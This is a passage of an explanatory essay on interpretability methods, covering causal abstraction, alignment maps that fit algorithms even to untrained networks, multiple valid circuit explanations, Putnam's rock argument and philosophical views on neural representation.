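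In a third task, the model read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then judged whether the sentiment was positive. The researchers trained a map so that copying the topic, entertainment or food, would change the judgement. The map also worked on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, making the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Testing on new words can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but it can't expose this one, because the model separates food from entertainment for new words too.

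### Checks before trusting a result

The most direct way to check a successful swap is to fit the same kind of map to a hypothesis that must be false, such as a carry that adds 7. If the false hypothesis scores as well as the original one, the score is weak evidence about what the network does. This check takes no more computation than the original search.

Researchers can also check where ordinary inputs lie. Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state to many points in the two dimensions that the map used and recorded the output at each. For genuine number agreement, sentences with singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects were in the plural region. For the parasites, both classes of input started in a region where the output didn't change, and the steering direction was perpendicular to the difference between the classes.

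Tracing what writes to a direction and what reads from it gives further evidence of what it represents. In GPT-2, the heads that signal the repeated name's position write to the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Its similarity to the direction that most affects the later heads' choice of name is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Searching in the vector between layers also helps, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position in the text must pass through it. But the gender and carry parasites were also in that vector, so finding a direction there does not guarantee that it is genuine.

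For decoders, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting which randomised networks served as controls, how uncertain the result is, and which alternatives remain open. Several controls are easy to run on artificial networks, such as randomising one block or shuffling the labels, but neuroscientists can't make an untrained copy of a monkey's brain for comparison. Jonas and Kording suggest that neuroscientists first try their methods on simulated processors, where they can record as much data as they like and check every conclusion against the circuit diagram.

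## Why identification is an inference to a model

In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear map could find a "carry" that adds 7, although no real carry does this. Sutter and colleagues relate this to a general trade-off, in which more flexible maps can find variables that a rotation misses but are also more likely to find variables that aren't there. If the map can be any function, even a perfect score on swaps is no evidence that the network follows a particular algorithm.

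To learn something from the score, researchers have to decide which maps and explanations to consider. They can then infer which of those explanations fits best. The conclusion that a state represents a departure time therefore depends partly on what they chose to consider.

### A map for every algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The result covers swaps between real inputs and needs five assumptions:

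1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has at least one possible state that leads to each output.
4. The network has room for the steps of the algorithm, in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

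Most large networks probably come close to meeting these. The hand-built network that compared pairs of objects doesn't, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) leave its first two units in the same state.

A version of the timetable example shows how such a map can work. A network receives a train's departure time and a walking time, and outputs the time to leave. One of its layers has a different state for every pair of inputs, in no particular arrangement. A researcher could label each state with the departure time and walking time that produced it. Another could label the same states with the time to leave and the walking time.

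Both researchers now run the network on a 17:40 train and a 25-minute walk, and copy a value from a run with an 18:10 train and a 15-minute walk.

| Labels on the states | Value copied | State with the required labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure time and walk | Departure at 18:10 | The state for an 18:10 train and a 25-minute walk | 17:45 |
| Leaving time and walk | Leaving at 17:55 | The state for an 18:20 train and a 25-minute walk | 17:55 |

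Each output is what that researcher's algorithm predicts. In the commuter's case, the experimenter could use 17:45 and 17:55 to tell the two readings apart because S had been chosen before the test. Here each map determines what to change, so both readings pass. If no input has the labels a swap requires, the map can use a spare state that happens to give the right output.

The map works like a lookup table, and a large enough table can carry out the algorithm by itself. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

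### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The researchers therefore tried to learn such maps. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can compute a complicated function and then undo it exactly.

They first repeated the search for the two comparisons in a network that judges pairs of objects. Rotations again worked much better in the early part of the network than in the last layer, but with the reversible maps the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The apparent location of the comparisons therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex map even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

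One algorithm, which just keeps the first object's identity, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect their reversible networks were too small for it. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty of finding these maps as a sign of how contrived they are.

In the next test, Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights completed sentences like the one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet the reversible maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models. An untrained model can't pick out the right name, so that ability must have come from the map. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a network that already gives the right answers.

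The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into its training. The most complex map scored nearly 100% before, during and after that point, so its score didn't show when the model had learned anything. The accuracy of a rotation roughly followed the model's progress and approached 100% only at the end. This is some reason to trust rotations more, though the researchers say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also perform part of the task themselves.

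The complex maps did fail a different test. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low.

### Counting explanations of a staircase lamp

Rival explanations can also arise without a complicated map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

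They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read the units of each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a unit adds the two switch positions, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "at least one switch is up" if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and "both switches are up" if only 2 does. The way one unit is read also has to fit the way the units before and after it are read. Even so, each circuit had 535.8 possible readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

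Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for the lamp, searching for groups of units that would pass every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with one another, because they describe different steps or put the same step in different places.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had only one explanation when the search began with circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one when it began with algorithms.

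These counts are high partly because the standards are lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers by itself, even if the full network mainly relies on something else. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence that the omitted parts make no difference. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

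Larger models have the problem too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but the different circuits there compute the same function, so what the model computes is less uncertain than where it computes it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

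*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several circuits that perform the same task but share few connections. This can happen because many parts of a model add their contributions together. If four parts contribute 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the model answers "yes" when the total is above 6, then either of two separate pairs is enough, 5 and 2 or 4 and 3. Backup pathways can hide the effect of silencing a state, but here each pair already explains the answer before anyone intervenes.

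Networks that behave identically can also use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all determined without error whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest group of units that carried this variable in swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that every physical system that meets some minimal conditions implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion.

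Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, in four seconds. Someone could argue that it runs a machine that alternates between A and B by defining A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", so that the rock goes A, B, A, B. Shagrir (2012) notes in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that if this argument is right, it may be trivial to say that a brain carries out a computation. Shagrir also mentions an earlier example from Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person under a suitable classification of its states.

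The usual reply is that the rock matches only the sequence that actually happened, whereas a real machine would also have behaved correctly if it had started in another state or received another input. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that physical systems can meet even this requirement if we may group their states however we like. Chalmers's reply, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Putnam's conclusion but accepts that his argument shows we need a better account of implementation. In Chalmers's account, the machine's state has several parts, and each needs its own physical counterpart with the right causes and effects. According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, most defenders of computational theories have also added constraints.

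Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about networks as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because its maps pass the causal and counterfactual tests meant to block his. But the theorem is weaker in that it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, whereas Putnam's argument applies even to a rock, which doesn't solve any problem. The 100% scores on untrained language models narrow that difference.

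Shagrir argues that the replies to Putnam still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds. The networks that compute the lamp are a modest example of multiple implementation, since two algorithms fit one network perfectly.

### What eight matches in ten can show

Experiments can still help us choose between rival explanations. Suppose the experimenter repeats the commuter's swap on ten evenings with the 25-minute walk. If S holds the departure time, the commuter should leave at 17:45. Experiments sometimes go wrong, so let the chance of this result on each evening be 0.9 if S holds the departure time and 0.2 if S holds the leaving time. The commuter leaves at 17:45 on eight of the ten evenings.

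Each match multiplies the odds in favour of the departure time by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If the two readings were equally likely at the start, the odds are now

4.5⁸ × 0.125² ≈ 2,600 to 1.

A sceptic who initially thought the leaving time 1,000 times more likely would now favour the departure time by 2.6 to 1. People who start with very different odds can therefore come to favour the same interpretation, if they agree about what each interpretation predicts.

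A third reading is that S holds the latest moment to be on the platform. This reading also predicts 17:45 on all ten evenings, with the same chance of 0.9. Each match multiplies its odds against the departure time by 0.9/0.9, and each miss by 0.1/0.1, so the odds stay the same. If all three readings started out equally likely, the departure time and the platform time now each have a probability of about one half. Another thousand evenings of the same kind would not change that. Someone who started out thinking the departure time three times as likely as the platform time would still think so.

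Evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only if they give it different probabilities. These two make different predictions for an evening when the station shuts its gates five minutes early. If the chances of a match are again 0.9 and 0.2, three matches on such evenings favour the departure time by 4.5³, or about 91 to 1.

The calculation also can't show that the right hypothesis is missing. With five matches in ten, it would favour the leaving time over the departure time by about 18 to 1. But if S held the leaving time, exactly five matches would occur only about 3% of the time, so the better of the two hypotheses would still fit poorly. The odds are also misleading if the evenings aren't independent. For example, equipment that always replaces more than S would distort the results of all ten in the same way.

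Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. In their example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. What researchers can identify therefore depends on what they can do to the system.

### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation of a network as a surrogate model, a simpler model that researchers use in place of the network to answer chosen questions. They have to specify three things: the questions and how much each one counts, the explanations they will admit, and a measure of error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error

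L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where q stands for a question and D measures how far apart two answers are.

Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. The questions are what the network will output after each swap, all weighted equally. The admissible explanations are the ways of matching the algorithm to the network through permitted maps. The error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the accuracy is 1 − L.

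The commuter example has three admissible explanations. The table assumes that S holds the departure time, and gives the error in minutes for each explanation when the experimenter copies in S from the day of the 18:10 train.

| Question: when does the commuter leave? | Departure time | Leaving time | Platform time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the 15-minute walk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the 25-minute walk | 0 | 10 | 0 |
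| With the 15-minute walk and the gates shutting early | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

A researcher who asks only about the 15-minute walk finds that three readings tie and should report all of them. The paper calls a task identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter. A decoder or a search usually returns only one explanation, so a reader may not notice that others did equally well.

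The lowest error also shows whether the list includes a good explanation. If even the best surrogate is off by 20 minutes on average, researchers need better candidates, even if one of the existing ones is a clear winner. The paper suggests assigning a probability to each explanation and updating it as results come in, as in the calculation about the ten evenings. The probability stays spread over tied explanations until someone asks a question that separates them.

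When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers can narrow them down by asking more questions about the system or by allowing fewer explanations. Asking more questions adds new facts, but shortening the list of explanations does not, so it needs some other justification.

### Which restrictions narrow the field

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily use a weighted sum, and in the Pythia experiment the accuracy of rotations depended on what the model had learned. But a researcher who allows only linear maps can't discover that a network stores something in another way. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction represents the symbol and its length represents the symbol's place in the sequence. Linear maps can also succeed for the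 wrong reason, as parasite features show.

Even a rotation can leave open whether the network in the timetable example has already done the subtraction. Suppose one unit holds the departure time and another holds the length of the walk. The leaving time is the first minus the second, which is a weighted sum, so a rotation can find a direction for it. On an evening with a 17:40 train and a 25-minute walk, copying in a leaving time of 17:55 along this direction adds 20 minutes to the first unit and subtracts 20 from the second. The units now hold 18:00 and 5 minutes, and the output is 17:55. But the departure time also has its own direction, and swapping in a departure time of 18:10 along it gives 17:45. Both swaps are linear and both succeed. The researcher can conclude that the subtraction hasn't happened yet only because the departure time can still be changed separately from the walk.

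Preferring simple explanations seems reasonable because learning appears to favour compact solutions, so a short algorithm may be closer to what the network learned. But this preference often doesn't determine which explanation to choose. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit. *The Dead Salmons* describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so neither is simpler.

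Simplicity matters for deciding what counts as an error. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no errors. Saying that the network misrepresents the pair means preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that preference would be easier to justify if the larger system treated the response as a mistake and tended to correct it.

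Another proposal is to require natural vehicles, such as a group of neurons or a direction, and to exclude states that a researcher has assembled from across the network to make a map work. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under every matching intervention doesn't show where each variable is. It therefore uses a stricter definition that gives each variable a separate block of the network. This definition helps only after someone has chosen how to divide the network into variables, and a cleverly chosen map can produce a contrived division that still has separate blocks.

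Contrived maps also give perfect control, so the better argument for natural vehicles is that they should generalize to new cases. If a network uses its own states to sort a new kind of object into "same" and "different", a variable made of those states should still work, whereas a lookup table has no entry for the new object.

Some philosophers would instead use independent facts about content. If we already knew from the commuter's history that S is about trains, we could rule out algorithms that use S for something else. This avoids circularity only if something other than the algorithm determines the content. Theories that base content on evolution or learning may meet this condition, but they give conflicting results for the frog, and their implications for a language model are unclear. Nobody yet has independent facts about the content of most states inside a network.

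Predicting behaviour on new inputs is the most useful of these constraints because the system's actual behaviour can show that the researcher's prediction is wrong. This test exposed the complex maps in the experiment with names. It also fits what researchers usually want, which is to learn from a few examples what a system will do on others, or after more training. Counterfactual simulation has shown that linear maps can help with this. But success on new inputs isn't proof, since the parasite map for sentiment passed that test too.

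### Deciphering a computer found on a beach

Even if all these checks favour the departure time, philosophers disagree about whether researchers have discovered a fact about S or found a good way of describing it.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, compares neuroscience to finding a computer on a beach and working out what it does. After pressing some keys, you might guess that it adds numbers. You would then call one pulse a 1 and another a 0, and use arithmetic to predict how the circuits behave. Archaeologists did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears that tracks the sun and moon. They describe a pin that slides in a slot as reproducing an irregularity in the moon's motion, in effect using the sky as a model of the gears.

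Richmond thinks neuroscientists use the environment as a model of the brain in the same way. A neuroscientist who says that a brain area represents faces is proposing that the relation between what things look like and whether they are faces is a good guide to how the area turns inputs into outputs. Scientists can test that proposal without defining representation, just as an ecologist can discover that losing trees harmed the local fish even though biologists have no agreed definition of a tree.

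Scientists can therefore treat errors differently for different purposes. When they call the face response to an electrical socket a misrepresentation, they mark it as a departure from the pattern the model is meant to capture. Researchers interested in why people see faces in sockets can build a model that includes those cases.

The problem is that too many things can model a brain. Richmond accepts that if being a good model were enough for being represented, everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. He therefore explains what scientists gain from the idea of representation, but not what representation is. A realist can object that this leaves out the most interesting fact, which is that the train timetable is a good guide to S because the commuter read it, whereas another commuter's brain had nothing to do with S. Richmond agrees that evolution or design often explains why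 such models work, but denies that either is necessary.

Frances Egan holds that the scientific theory proper is the mathematical description of what a mechanism computes. On her view, content is a gloss that connects the mathematics to the abilities people want explained. The fly's steering circuit shows why this view is attractive. The formula for the PFL3 cells takes two angles and gives a firing rate, and it would be just as accurate if nobody called one angle the heading and the other the goal.

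But the formula doesn't explain why the fly gets where it is going. That depends on how the heading bump relates to the direction the fly faces. Egan can answer that the gloss is meant to supply this connection. Critics reply with a dilemma that Richmond describes. If the gloss adds nothing to the theory, Egan seems to agree with those who say that brains have no representations. If it adds a substantial fact, the view is hard to distinguish from ordinary realism. Richmond proposes to stop asking which states are representations.

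Shea is a realist about content. Burnston's *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* reports Shea's argument that countless processes could produce the same behaviour but only some of them occur inside the animal, so there must be a fact about how the animal represents the world. Researchers find that fact by identifying parts that stand in useful relations to the environment and checking that the causal steps between those parts carry out an algorithm for the task. On this view, the relation between S and the train's departure helps explain why the commuter gets home, whether or not anyone is studying the commuter.

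The lamp networks are a difficulty for this argument, because even looking inside them left thousands of possible explanations. Shea could answer that many of those would fail a stricter test of what each part contributes. Burnston raises a separate problem. Many neurons in areas such as the prefrontal cortex respond to several task features at once, so researchers often can't assign one content to one part. Instead, they find patterns across the whole population. Burnston remains a realist and proposes telling vehicles apart by the different effects that task features have on those patterns. This approach also suits artificial networks, where a variable often has its own direction but no units of its own.

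Realism best explains why the same model of S keeps working on new evenings. It is less convincing where the causal facts don't settle what a network represents, as when one company uses a network to count people and another uses the same network to find objects that look like faces. Whether a response is an error then depends on what people want from the network, as Richmond would expect. All three views are consistent with the same recordings and predict the same result from every swap, so further experiments on S won't favor one over another.

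### Why the choice of model doesn't make the answer arbitrary

*The Dead Salmons* argues that once researchers have chosen the questions, the explanations to compare and the measure of error, the system determines which explanation has the lowest error. Making these choices therefore doesn't let researchers get whatever answer they like. Similarly, the distance between two towns depends on whether we measure it along the road or in a straight line, but once we have chosen, we can't decide what the distance will be.

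In the commuter example, a researcher who prefers the leaving time can't make it the best explanation by choosing convenient questions. Omitting the evenings with the longer walk only makes it tie with its rivals on the ordinary evenings. The researcher could still get that result by excluding the departure time from the list of admissible explanations, but readers can object to that if the researcher reports the list.

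A realist needs this discipline as much as anyone, because evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which one is real. Sometimes no further evidence may be available. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists can predict where a planet will be next year without determining which formulation is real.

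When several explanations of a state fit the evidence equally well, researchers can keep what the explanations have in common. If the station never shuts its gates early, they may be unable to tell whether S holds the train's departure time or the latest time to be on the platform. Either way, S holds a time at the station, and the commuter subtracts the walking time from it.
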